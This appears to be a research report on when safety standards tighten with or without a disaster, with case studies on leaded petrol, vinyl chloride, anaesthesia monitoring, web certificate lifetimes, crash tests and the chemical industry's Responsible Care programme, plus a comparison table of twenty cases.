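Leaded petrol's disaster came early, in October 1924, when five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made the lead additive for petrol. Several cities and states banned leaded petrol, and producers stopped selling it for about a year. In 1926 a committee of experts working for the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed. The federal government then set no binding limit on lead in petrol for almost half a century.

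In 1973 the EPA began a programme to bring lead down to 0.5 grams per gallon by 1980 at large refineries and by 1982 at small ones. Refiners could average this over all their petrol, so the more unleaded petrol they sold, the more lead they could add to the rest. A later version limited leaded petrol itself to 1.1 grams per gallon. On March 4, 1985, the agency announced that this limit would drop to 0.5 grams in July and 0.1 grams on January 1, 1986. That was a cut of about 90% in ten months, which the agency had proposed only the previous summer.

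The health evidence had become much stronger. A national survey of thousands of Americans found that the average level of lead in their blood fell by 37% between 1976 and 1980, closely following the fall in the amount of lead in petrol. Even small amounts of lead can harm a child's developing brain. According to *EPA's Lead Phasedown Action* (Wilson, 1985), the agency expected the new limit to spare 172,000 children from harmful effects in 1986 alone.

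In *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, EPA economists Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) also estimated that the rule would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986 and bring benefits of about $7.8 billion. Three-quarters of the benefits came from lower blood pressure in adults, for which the evidence was new and the agency was still seeking more. Without the blood pressure gains, the benefits were still about three times the cost. Much of the remainder had little to do with health. Leaded petrol corroded engines and exhaust systems, and some drivers were ruining their catalytic converters by using it because it was cheaper.

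As with CFCs, cost-benefit analysis supported the stricter rule. In 1982 the Reagan administration had been considering looser limits on lead. The economists' figures made that position hard to defend, and they came from a type of analysis that the administration itself favoured.

The EPA did not cut the limit to zero because some older engines relied on lead to protect their valves. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, noted that the EPA thought such engines needed 0.04 to 0.07 grams per gallon but had not specifically examined farm machinery. Refiners could also earn credits by cutting lead early and use them until the end of 1987, so some petrol contained more than 0.1 grams per gallon after the deadline. The tightening lasted. By 1995 leaded fuel made up only 0.6% of petrol sales, according to the EPA, and a ban on selling it for road use took effect on January 1, 1996.

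### Vinyl chloride in 1974

Factories make the plastic PVC from vinyl chloride gas in large vessels. In the early 1970s, workers still climbed into the vessels to chip residue off the walls, breathing the gas as they worked. The US limit for the gas in air was 500 parts per million (ppm).

Between September 1967 and December 1973, doctors diagnosed angiosarcoma of the liver in four men who had worked at a B.F. Goodrich plant near Louisville, Kentucky. CDC's *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Among Polyvinyl Chloride Workers* (1974) reports that the United States had only about 25 cases of this cancer a year, and that the four men came from a section with about 270 workers. Doctors had diagnosed two of the men with cirrhosis and found the cancer only at autopsy. The plant's physician, John Creech, realised that the patients had all worked in the same place.

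The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, moved quickly through 1974:

- On January 22 Goodrich reported the first three deaths to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research body, which told OSHA the same day.
- On February 15 OSHA held a hearing. It learned that the Italian researcher Cesare Maltoni had produced the same cancer in rats at 250 ppm.
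- On April 5 OSHA issued an emergency limit of 50 ppm.
- On April 15 OSHA learned of a study that the chemical industry had funded, in which two of 200 mice developed the cancer at 50 ppm.
- On May 10 OSHA proposed to allow "no detectable level", which in practice meant about 1 ppm, and it held hearings in June and July.
- On October 4 OSHA published the permanent limit, an average of 1 ppm over eight hours with peaks of no more than 5 ppm for up to 15 minutes.

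OSHA's *Standard for Exposure to Vinyl Chloride* (1974) shows that the ceiling on exposure fell from 500 ppm to 5 ppm, a very large cut in under nine months. People usually call it a 500-fold tightening rather than a hundredfold one, but that slightly overstates the change because it compares the old ceiling with the new average limit of 1 ppm. The law contributed to the speed, because an emergency limit expired after six months and OSHA wanted a permanent one in place by then.

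Companies sued, and the new limit took effect in April 1975, three months late. The Second Circuit upheld it in *Society of the Plastics Industry, Inc. v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (1975), which lists warnings that the industry had not acted on. A 1949 Soviet study found liver damage in 15 of 45 workers. Dow Chemical recommended a limit of 50 ppm in 1961, but the rest of the industry kept to 500. In 1970 an Italian scientist reported cancers in rats, though the exposure was 30,000 ppm. The lag was about four years from the Italian report and 25 from the Soviet study.

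Regulators did not have all of these warnings. By January 1973 companies knew of tumours in rats at 250 ppm but kept the result confidential. The court wrote that they revealed it to NIOSH at a meeting that July. NIOSH's director, Marcus Key, disputed this in a letter to a chemistry magazine. He said that nobody at the meeting had mentioned liver tumours or Maltoni, and that he first heard of them on the day Goodrich reported the deaths. By his account, the government received the most useful scientific warning a year late.

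### The forecasts of ruin

The plastics industry said it could not meet the proposed limit. *The Unsung Hero in American Innovation* (Mouzoon and Lincoln, 2011), written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes the industry's trade association as saying that producers would have to "close down immediately". It also cites an industry-commissioned study that forecast the loss of 1.7 to 2.2 million jobs and a shutdown of car manufacturing. The study assumed that PVC would disappear. Rolman (1974), in *Vinyl Chloride Costs On Safety Seen High*, reported a milder forecast from an executive at the manufacturer Tenneco, who said it would take two to three years and at least $10 million to get down to five times the proposed limit.

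OSHA admitted that nobody had shown that PVC plants could reach 1 ppm. It argued that nobody could know until companies had tried, and noted that Goodrich had cut average exposure at several plants from 35–40 ppm to 12–13 ppm in about half a year. Workers would wear respirators where engineering controls fell short.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) found that the main producers complied fully with OSHA's vinyl chloride rule within 18 months. They spent $228 million to $278 million, while OSHA's consultant had forecast about $1 billion. Within a year Goodrich had developed a process that kept the gas away from workers, and it licensed the technology to competitors. Firestone, which had said the rule would drive it out of plastics, was planning a new PVC plant by 1976. New cases of the liver cancer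 caused by vinyl chloride have almost stopped among these workers.

Supporters of regulation often cite this case, but it is not enough to generalise from alone. The Office of Technology Assessment also looked at other rules. Textile mills met a 1978 limit on cotton dust for about a third of the expected cost, partly because foreign competition was already pushing them to buy new machines. Secondary lead smelters, which recycle scrap lead, did much worse. In 1978 OSHA cut the limit for lead in workplace air from 200 to 50 micrograms per cubic metre and gave these smelters five years to rebuild their plants. The new technology OSHA was counting on was never widely adopted, and the one American smelter that tried a promising process went bankrupt. In 1994 most of these plants still exceeded even the old limit and relied on respirators instead.

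### Was the cluster of deaths a disaster?

Falk and Steenland (1998) wrote in *Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride* that Goodrich's announcement "set off a rapid chain of events". The announcement was sudden and widely noticed, people had died, and OSHA openly responded to it. It comes close to what Birkland calls a potential focusing event. People who believe that safety rules tighten only after deaths can reasonably cite this case.

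Vinyl chloride fits better under continuing harm than under disaster, though it is a borderline case. The four men died between January 1968 and December 1973, and nothing happened at the plant on the day Goodrich made its report, so only the discovery was sudden. If every sudden discovery of old deaths counted as a disaster, almost no cases of continuing harm would be left, because somebody always has to notice a pattern before anyone can act on it. A count of standards that tightened without a disaster should show the result both with and without vinyl chloride.

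The cancer's rarity mattered a great deal, because four cases of lung cancer among 270 factory workers would have surprised nobody, and the deaths might have gone on for years. Everyone knew about road deaths, by contrast, and had got used to them. How quickly people respond to a harm seems to depend partly on how much it stands out from what they expect, which is a poor guide to how many people it kills.

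### The usual pace of workplace rules

The speed of the vinyl chloride standard was very unusual for OSHA. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined all 58 significant standards OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took an average of seven years and nine months. The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolding in construction, took 19 years. By GAO's dates, OSHA completed about 20 of the 58 within five years.

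These times leave out much of the delay. GAO counted from when OSHA publicly said it was working on a standard, which could be long after the hazard was discovered. It also counted only finished standards, so it left out silica dust and beryllium, which OSHA had been working on since 1997 and 2000 respectively and did not complete until 2016 or later. A court struck down the quickest standard in the sample, which updated the limits for hundreds of chemicals at once.

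OSHA officials and outside experts told GAO that the agency had slowed down because of extra procedures since 1980, shifting priorities and demanding courts. The agency must show, industry by industry, that employers can meet a standard and afford it. It could no longer easily set a limit before knowing whether companies could reach it, as it had in 1974. It issued no emergency standards between 1983 and 2021, when it issued two during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Supreme Court blocked the broader one.

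Disasters did not reliably speed up rulemaking either. In 2006 the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, recommended that OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, issue a rule on combustible dust after explosions had killed workers at several plants. Two years later sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 people. In 2012 a witness told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees labour law, that there was still no rule. OSHA stopped work on the rule in 2017.

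Deadlines may have helped more. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those took an average of four years and seven months, about half as long as the others. The deadlines may not have caused the difference, since Congress may have picked the most urgent cases, and it exempted at least three of them from some of the usual procedures. But the first car safety standards and the vinyl chloride limit also came out under legal deadlines. EPA officials told GAO that the Clean Air Act helps them by requiring regular reviews of certain air pollution standards. OSHA has no duty to review its standards regularly. In its first two years it adopted a large body of existing industry and federal standards, and four decades later the vast majority had not changed.

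## When have industries tightened their own standards?

Industry bodies had written many of OSHA's original standards. An industry can revise its own standards without waiting for a regulator, but then it needs another way to enforce them. The systems below differ mainly in who made companies comply.

| System | Who could make non-compliance costly | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia monitoring | Courts and malpractice insurers | Detailed national standards in 1986, where none had existed |
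| Web certificates | Browser makers | Maximum lifetime fell from 60 months to 398 days by 2020 and 200 days in 2026 |
| Small overlap crash test | Car buyers, using insurers' ratings | Most of the models that carmakers strengthened earned the top rating within four years |
| Automatic braking pledge | Car buyers and, potentially, the federal regulator | Nearly all new cars had the equipment by 2023 |
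| Responsible Care (chemicals) | The industry's own trade association | Members did not cut pollution faster than other companies |

### Anaesthesia

On April 22, 1982, ABC television broadcast "The Deep Sleep", a programme about anaesthetic accidents. In *Looking Back* (2007), the anaesthetist Ellison Pierce quotes the announcer's warning that 6,000 patients would die or suffer brain damage that year. These deaths were a continuing harm, since they happened one at a time in different hospitals. Some followed simple mistakes, such as putting the breathing tube into the oesophagus instead of the windpipe, missing a hose that had come loose from the ventilator, or leaving the room during an operation.

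The accidents were also expensive. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) reports that anaesthetists made up 3% of the medical faculty at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts. *The Evolution of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Movement in America* (2021) describes a safety crisis for patients and an insurance crisis for their doctors. Better monitoring seemed likely to help with both. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps*, a review of insurance claims, found that the accidents the reviewers thought extra monitoring could have prevented cost 11 times as much to settle as the others.

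Harvard insured its own hospitals against malpractice, and its insurer wanted to know how many accidents were preventable. A committee under John Eichhorn reviewed past claims and wrote minimum requirements, which the anaesthesia department adopted on March 25, 1985, and revised that July (dates from the APSF Newsletter's *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring?*). An anaesthetist had to stay with the patient throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, and continuously monitor breathing and circulation. Ventilators needed an alarm that sounded if a hose came loose. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1987), in *From the Literature*, expected most anaesthetists to reply that they had been doing all this for years, but nationwide insurance data showed that even such basic monitoring was missing in many of the cases that went wrong.

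The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar standards for the whole country in October 1986, 19 months after Harvard did. That was four and a half years after the broadcast, just inside the five-year cutoff for a fast change. The vote passed easily because most anaesthetists already did most of what the standards required.

The society was more cautious about two new instruments. A pulse oximeter shines light through a fingertip to measure the oxygen in the blood. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the breath, which shows within seconds if a breathing tube is in the oesophagus. The 1986 standards only encouraged their use, since many hospitals did not yet own them. The society made oximetry compulsory in 1989 and capnography later.

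The society had no inspectors, so it relied on the legal force of the word "standards", which both it and Harvard chose deliberately over "guidelines". A doctor who ignored a published standard of care and injured a patient would almost certainly lose the lawsuit. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* (Islam and Auerbach) reports that American anaesthetists adopted the standards almost universally.

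### Did the monitoring save lives?

In 1989 Eichhorn published a count of serious accidents among about a million relatively healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals. There were 10 among 757,000 patients before the standards and one among 244,000 afterwards. The rate fell by about two-thirds, but there were only 11 accidents in total. If the standards had made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this favourable about one time in five. Eichhorn also cites a later review with more patients, which found a more than fivefold reduction.

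He puts more weight on the insurance premiums. Harvard's anaesthetists paid 66% less in 1991 than in 1986, and he points out that actuaries do not cut premiums out of charity. Premiums also depend on investment returns and competition between insurers, so they are an imperfect measure of safety. They are probably more reliable at Harvard than elsewhere, because an insurer that covers a single group of hospitals has to base its premiums fairly closely on that group's own claims.

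Randomised trials of pulse oximetry are less encouraging. *Pulse oximetry for perioperative monitoring* (Pedersen, Nicholson and colleagues, 2014) reviewed five trials with 22,992 patients. The largest, in Denmark, randomly assigned 20,802 patients to be monitored with or without an oximeter. Staff with oximeters diagnosed low blood oxygen 19 times as often and gave more oxygen in response. Yet 10% of their patients had complications after surgery, compared with 9.4% of the others, and equal numbers died in hospital. The review found no evidence that oximetry changes patients' outcomes.

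This is a good reason to doubt that oximeters prevent ordinary complications, but a much weaker reason to doubt the standards. At Harvard's rate before 1985, a trial the size of the Danish one would include less than one serious accident among healthy patients on average, so it could not have detected even a drop to zero. The trials also tested only the oximeter, not the effect of the anaesthetist staying in the room, and nobody would approve a trial in which some anaesthetists left.

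The oximeter also makes the Harvard figures harder to interpret. Hospitals were buying the instruments at about the time the standards came in, so we cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the equipment. The standards probably reduced accidents, because they directly addressed the known causes, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

The threat of lawsuits that made doctors comply has also discouraged further tightening of this kind. Eichhorn thinks the society is highly unlikely to write new detailed standards of care, partly because of their legal implications. The society now prefers advisory documents based on long reviews of the evidence.

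### Web certificates

When a browser opens a secure website, it has to check that it has reached the real site. The site presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to an encryption key. A company called a certificate authority signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Each browser maker decides which authorities to trust, and its browser warns users away from a site whose certificate comes from any other source.

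A certificate confirms who controlled a site's name when the authority issued it. If the name is later sold, the old owner may still hold a valid certificate for it. A thief who copies the site's private key can also impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The authority can revoke a certificate early, but browsers often cannot look up revocations quickly or reliably. They can check an expiry date without a lookup by comparing it with today's date.

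The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body in which certificate authorities and browser makers vote separately, sets the rules for website security certificates. Since 2012 the maximum lifetime of a certificate has fallen in steps, with two more reductions to come.

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | 60 months |
| April 2015 | 39 months |
| March 2018 | 825 days |
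| September 2020 | 398 days |
| March 2026 | 200 days |
| March 2027 | 100 days |
| March 2029 | 47 days |

The 2020 step was the most contested. The forum had rejected a limit of 398 days in 2017 and adopted one of 825 days instead. Google proposed 398 days again in 2019. Every browser maker that voted supported the proposal, but about two-thirds of the authorities voted against it, and the forum's rules require two-thirds of authorities to agree. The authorities argued that their customers, many of whom replaced certificates by hand, would have to replace them more than twice as often for little benefit.

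In February 2020 Apple announced, without needing a vote, that its devices would reject certificates issued from September 1 with a lifetime of more than 398 days. A website that iPhone users could not open without a warning would be almost useless to most businesses, so authorities had to stop selling longer certificates. Google and Mozilla then adopted the same limit, and the forum added it to its rules. The limit took effect less than a year after the failed vote.

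In the next vote, in April 2025, 25 authorities voted for the schedule that ends at 47 days, five abstained and none voted against, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025). Apple proposed the schedule, and Sectigo, a large authority, endorsed it along with Google and Mozilla. The authorities may have found the arguments persuasive or concluded that Apple would act anyway. They also had less to lose than in 2019, since more of their customers had automated renewals and several authorities sold software to do this. The first step took effect on schedule, and in *47 day certificates* Hicks is already advising administrators to prepare for the second.

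The schedule also requires authorities to check more often who controls a domain name. A check now stays valid for many months, but by 2029 it will expire after 10 days. The forum gave several other reasons for shortening certificate lifetimes, including limiting the damage when an authority issues a certificate by mistake and letting the web replace a weak encryption algorithm sooner.

Nobody has shown how many attacks the shorter lifetimes prevent. TWCA, a Taiwanese certificate authority, gave this as one reason for abstaining, in a statement reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. It accepted that shorter lifetimes reduce risk but called the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic, and it worried that some sites that failed to automate would give up encryption. The certificate limits are a clear case of successful tightening, with lifetimes falling about 39-fold over 17 years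 if the schedule holds, but the safety gain is inferred from how attacks work.

### Was DigiNotar the trigger?

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued more than 500 fraudulent certificates. Someone used one issued for Google's sites to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar within days of the discovery, and the company went bankrupt in September. The harm may have been severe for an Iranian dissident whose email the government could now read, so the breach could reasonably count as a disaster.

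The forum adopted its first general rules that winter, including the 60-month limit and the later cut to 39 months. It had published a draft for comment in April 2011, months before the DigiNotar breach, so the breach at most sped up their adoption and gave authorities a reason to accept them. The elixir poisonings of 1937 had a similar effect, but they also produced a new central requirement.

The DigiNotar attack explains the later steps even less. In 2025 the CA/Browser Forum cited research on outdated certificates, the unreliability of revocation and the benefits of automation, and did not present the change as a response to any one attack. A one-year limit would not have stopped the DigiNotar intruder, because the fraudulent Google certificate was in use within weeks. The 2020 and 2025 changes are therefore better examples of tightening without a disaster than the original rules.

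### Crash tests by insurers

American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. By 2012 almost every model did well in its existing frontal test, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier. People were still dying in frontal crashes, and the institute's researchers found that many of these crashes involved only the outer edge of the car, as when it clips a tree or an oncoming vehicle. The force misses the main energy-absorbing beams and can push the front wheel into the driver's legs.

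In August 2012 the institute introduced a test to reproduce this. A car travelling at 40 miles per hour strikes a rigid barrier with the outer quarter of its front on the driver's side. Of the first 11 cars tested, all from luxury or near-luxury brands, two were rated "good", the top rating, one was "acceptable", and the other eight were "marginal" or "poor".

The institute cannot ban a car, but carmakers advertise its awards, and it soon required a decent result in the new test for its top award. By mid-2016, manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 models, by the institute's count, and nearly three-quarters of those then earned a "good" rating. This was quick for an industry that normally redesigns a model about every five years. A scientific warning about a continuing harm, rather than a particular crash, prompted the changes.

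Some manufacturers had done no more than the test required. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a "good" rating on the driver's side. Only one would have earned "good" on the passenger's side too. In some models the manufacturer had visibly strengthened only the driver's side. The institute started rating the passenger's side in 2017, and manufacturers began to improve that side as well. This suggests that a rating can change a product fast, but mainly in the respects it measures, so the tester has to keep extending the test.

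### The automatic braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. In March 2016, twenty carmakers that sold more than 99% of cars in the United States promised to make it standard on virtually all new cars and light trucks by September 2022. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety brokered the pledge with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. NHTSA estimated that the pledge would make the equipment standard three years sooner than a regulation could.

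Consumer groups had asked NHTSA for a binding rule instead, and the agency turned them down, citing the pledge. The groups had some reason for suspicion, since a company that breaks a pledge pays no fine, but all twenty companies kept it. In December 2023 the institute reported that each had fitted the system to at least 95% of the light vehicles it built in the year from September 2022. The institute and NHTSA had published each company's progress every year, so it was easy to see which companies were behind. Rear-end crashes are about half as common in cars with automatic braking.

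The promise was modest, since a qualifying system only had to take about 10 miles per hour off the car's speed in a test at 12 or 25 miles per hour and did not have to detect pedestrians. Many carmakers would probably have fitted the technology within a few years without the promise, because it already existed, was getting cheaper, and was being rewarded in the institute's safety awards.

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to write a regulation, and the agency issued it in April 2024. It is much stricter than the pledge. A car must avoid hitting a stopped vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour without the driver's help, and it must detect pedestrians in the dark. The carmakers' trade association sued to block the regulation in January 2025, arguing that existing technology could not meet it at a practical cost. The regulation gave manufacturers until September 2029, so no car on sale in 2026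 had to comply.

The pledge and the regulation may complement each other. The pledge put a basic system in almost every new car at least six years before automakers would have to comply with the regulation, but the companies that accepted the pledge are fighting the stronger requirement. The consumer groups could fairly add that NHTSA might have finished its regulation earlier without a pledge to point to.

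### Responsible Care

In December 1984 toxic gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands. American chemical companies were already unpopular, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls also showed that people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so careful companies suffered for the failings of careless ones.

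The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, just under five years after Bhopal. It required every member to follow six codes containing more than 100 management practices, covering areas including pollution, process safety and emergency planning. By this report's definitions, this was a slow response to a disaster.

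The codes specified what companies had to organise but let them set their own goals. A company had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but it chose the amount. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that it could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members, but in the programme's first decade it never expelled one for falling short.

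### What King and Lenox found

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Only 130 of the companies belonged to Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, based on the smallest spill that a company must report to the government. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.

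They also had to allow for differences in plants' size and type. They fitted the curve E* = α + β₁s + β₂s² separately for each branch of the industry and each year, where s is a plant's number of employees and E* is its expected emissions. A plant that emitted more than E* was dirtier than others of its size and type. They averaged the difference between actual and expected emissions across each company's plants, and counted the company as improving if its average fell from one year to the next.

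Members started out dirtier than non-members, after adjusting for size and type of product, and then improved more slowly than the rest of the industry. Total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped mainly by turning critics' attention towards companies outside it. They see a risk that companies use membership to hide poor performance, because outsiders can't tell a poor performer that joins from a good one.

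The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, which removes any fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With that method, the estimate relies only on companies that joined or left the programme during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore urge caution about saying that the programme made members worse, but they are more confident that it did not make them better.

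Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, thought even this was hard to conclude from the evidence, because companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, a simple comparison would make the programme look worse than it was. They also distrusted the production figures that King and Lenox had used to estimate plants' size in earlier years, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

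Their remedy was to look for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. For example, if regulators put pressure on Dow Chemical over a plant in New Jersey, the company may become more likely to join, but that pressure should not directly affect how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. Using this method on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger again found no reduction in pollution, which supported the original conclusion even though the criticism of the earlier method was fair. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7 to 9% relative to that of non-members. A later version with more plants put the increase at about 16%.

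Calling Responsible Care a failure is accurate for pollution but probably too harsh for accidents. Among 2,963 plants over the same years, membership was associated with about three fewer accidents per 100 plants a year by one statistical method, a fall of 69%, and with 0.7 fewer by another. The estimates are far apart, but both point to an improvement. That would make sense for a programme that began after Bhopal, because an explosion can destroy a plant and damage the company's reputation overnight, whereas hardly anyone outside the industry notices if routine emissions fall more slowly than they might have.

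### Outside certification

King writes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, that the industry first resisted his findings and then responded constructively. The trade magazine Quality Digest reports that more than 60% of members took part in a voluntary review by their peers during the 1990s. In 2002 the association's board decided on a much stricter system, and from 2005 every member had to be certified by an outside auditor.

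Critics had asked for this reform, and two later studies looked for its effects. Both compared the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants, so that anything affecting the whole industry would cancel out. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined emissions at 821 plants and found no discernible effect on average.

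King is more optimistic. He cites his own 2005 research, in which members were more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. But certification became compulsory only that year, so he published too early to measure what certification achieved.

The disappointing result has two plausible explanations. First, the auditors certified that a company had a working management system, but the codes still did not say how far its emissions had to fall. Second, as Coglianese and Nash (2006) note in *Management-Based Strategies*, amendments to the Clean Air Act required companies to list their hazardous chemicals, work out what could go wrong and adopt a prevention plan, much as Responsible Care did. Non-members also had to do this, which would narrow any difference in accidents between them and members.

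### Why the other systems worked better

King argues that self-regulation needs a direct penalty for companies that fall short, impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. The other cases support this only in part. The insurance institute runs its crash tests without a forum of carmakers and cannot penalise anyone directly. Responsible Care added impartial checks, but researchers could detect no benefit.

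What a standard requires seems to matter at least as much as the checking. In three of these cases, an outsider could tell whether someone had met the standard without relying on that person's own judgement of what was enough. A browser can read an expiry date, a lawyer can find out whether an anaesthetist was in the room, and a crash test measures what happens to a dummy. Under Responsible Care's pollution code, by contrast, a company and its auditor could agree that the company had met the code while emissions barely changed.

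It also helped that those imposing the burden did not need the consent of those who bore it. Apple could overrule the certificate authorities because it controlled access to their customers. Insurers and juries did not have to get along with the anaesthetists they penalised. By contrast, the chemical association's board consisted of chemical executives, who would have had to punish their own peers, and competition law limited how far they could go. King and Lenox contrast the association with INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, which had the backing of a regulator that could shut a plant down.

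Cost probably explains part of why some standards succeeded and others did not, but not all of it. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) describes the requirements as affordable in every setting, and renewing a certificate costs very little once software does it. But carmakers strengthened the fronts of their cars even though this was expensive, and members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than non-members, who faced similar costs and had made no promise.

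Bhopal, the worst disaster in this group, led to the weakest standard. King and Lenox suggest this is because the disaster threatened the chemical industry's reputation, which a trade association can repair by changing what people think as well as what companies do. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch have no such option, because publicity does not restore fish stocks.

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, recommend private standards for governing AI, partly because industry bodies can revise them faster than legislatures can revise laws. They concede that such standards are not binding and that the industry may capture the bodies that write them. The certificate limits did change quickly, but Apple drove the 2020 change after the industry body had voted against it.

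## How often does tightening happen without a disaster?

Browser makers, crash testers and anaesthetists have all tightened standards without a disaster, but these examples don't show that such tightening is likely. "How often" could mean the share of major tightenings that had no disaster behind them, or the likelihood that an industry will tighten its standards if it hasn't had a disaster. People often confuse the two, but they can differ greatly. Only the second helps forecast what an industry that hasn't yet had a disaster will do.

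### Two rates that people confuse

Suppose we follow 200 hazards for ten years and record which ones cause a disaster and which ones regulators tighten the rules for.

| Invented hazards | Number | Rules tightened | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a disaster | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| Without a disaster | 190 | 19 | 10% |
| All | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |

Nineteen of the 25 tightenings (76%) happened without a disaster. But a hazard with a disaster was six times as likely to get stricter rules as a hazard without one.

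The share of tightenings that happened without a disaster is high only because so few of the hazards had one. If d is the proportion of hazards that had a disaster, a is the chance of tightening after one and b is the chance without one, the share is (1 − d)b / [(1 − d)b + da]. With a at 60% and b at 10%, the share is 76% if one in twenty hazards has a disaster and 14% if half do, although regulators respond the same way in both cases.

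Even the gap between 60% and 10% may not measure how much disasters affect whether rules tighten. Disasters happen more often in dangerous industries, and regulators may have been about to tighten the rules there anyway. Strict rules also prevent disasters, so an industry that tightens early may avoid one. A researcher can reduce this last problem by treating each year in each industry as a separate case, and recording whether the industry had a disaster in the previous five years and whether its rules tightened that year.

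### The cases side by side

The table below brings together twenty changes in safety standards. Where the lag depends heavily on the starting point, it gives more than one.

| Standard | Trigger | Size of change | Lag | Later loosening or delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifeboats (*Titanic*) | Disaster | A place for everyone on board | 21 months | No convention fully in force until 1933 |
| US drug safety (elixir) | Disaster | Makers had to show that new drugs were safe | 8 months | None; tightened again in 1962 |
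| Offshore platforms (Piper Alpha) | Disaster | A safety case for every installation | Just over 4 years | Operators finished in 1995 |
| Aircraft fuel tanks (TWA 800) | Disaster | Less flammable vapour in tanks | 12 years | About 9 more years to refit planes |
| Automatic train control (Darien) | Disaster | Automatic braking required by law | 39 years | Finished in 2020, five years late |
| Responsible Care (Bhopal) | Disaster | Six codes with over 100 practices | Just under 5 years | No outside audits until 2005 |
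| US reactor operation (Three Mile Island) | Near miss | Stricter operator training and evacuation plans | 9 to 14 months | NRC now rewriting its rules |
| Reactor emergency cooling | Scientific warning | Limit of 2,300°F on fuel tubes | Under 1 year from the tests; nearly 5 from the advisers' draft letter | None; cut to 2,200°F in 1973 |
| CFCs in US spray cans | Scientific warning | Nearly complete ban | Just under 4 years | None |
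| CFCs worldwide | Scientific warning | 50% cut, then a nearly complete ban | 13 years from the hypothesis; 28 months from the ozone hole | Some illegal production after 2012 |
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific warning | Four containment levels and some bans | 23 months | Mostly relaxed by 1982 |
| US government encryption | Scientific warning | Replacement of public-key algorithms | 28 years to a target date | Ordinary civilian systems have until 2035 |
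| Arsenic in US drinking water | Scientific warning | Limit cut fivefold | 2 years from the 1999 review; decades from the first evidence | Suppliers had until 2006 |
| Small overlap crash test | Scientific warning | New test of the car's outer front edge | No clear start | Passenger side not rated until 2017 |
| US car safety | Continuing harm | 20 federal standards | 10 years from the first House hearing | Airbags not required in all new cars until 1998 |
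| US car exhaust | Continuing harm | 90% cuts | Nearly 20 years from the smog research | Carmakers 5 to 20 years late |
| Lead in US petrol | Continuing harm | Limit cut by about 90% | About 60 years from the first deaths; 5 from the national blood survey | Credits usable until the end of 1987 |
| Vinyl chloride | Continuing harm | Ceiling cut from 500 to 5 ppm | Under 9 months from the company's report; 25 years from the first study | Three months late |
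| Anaesthesia monitoring | Continuing harm | First detailed national standards | 4½ years from the broadcast | None; oximeters compulsory from 1989 |
| Web certificates | Pressure from browser makers | Lifetime cut from 60 months to 200 days | No clear start | None |

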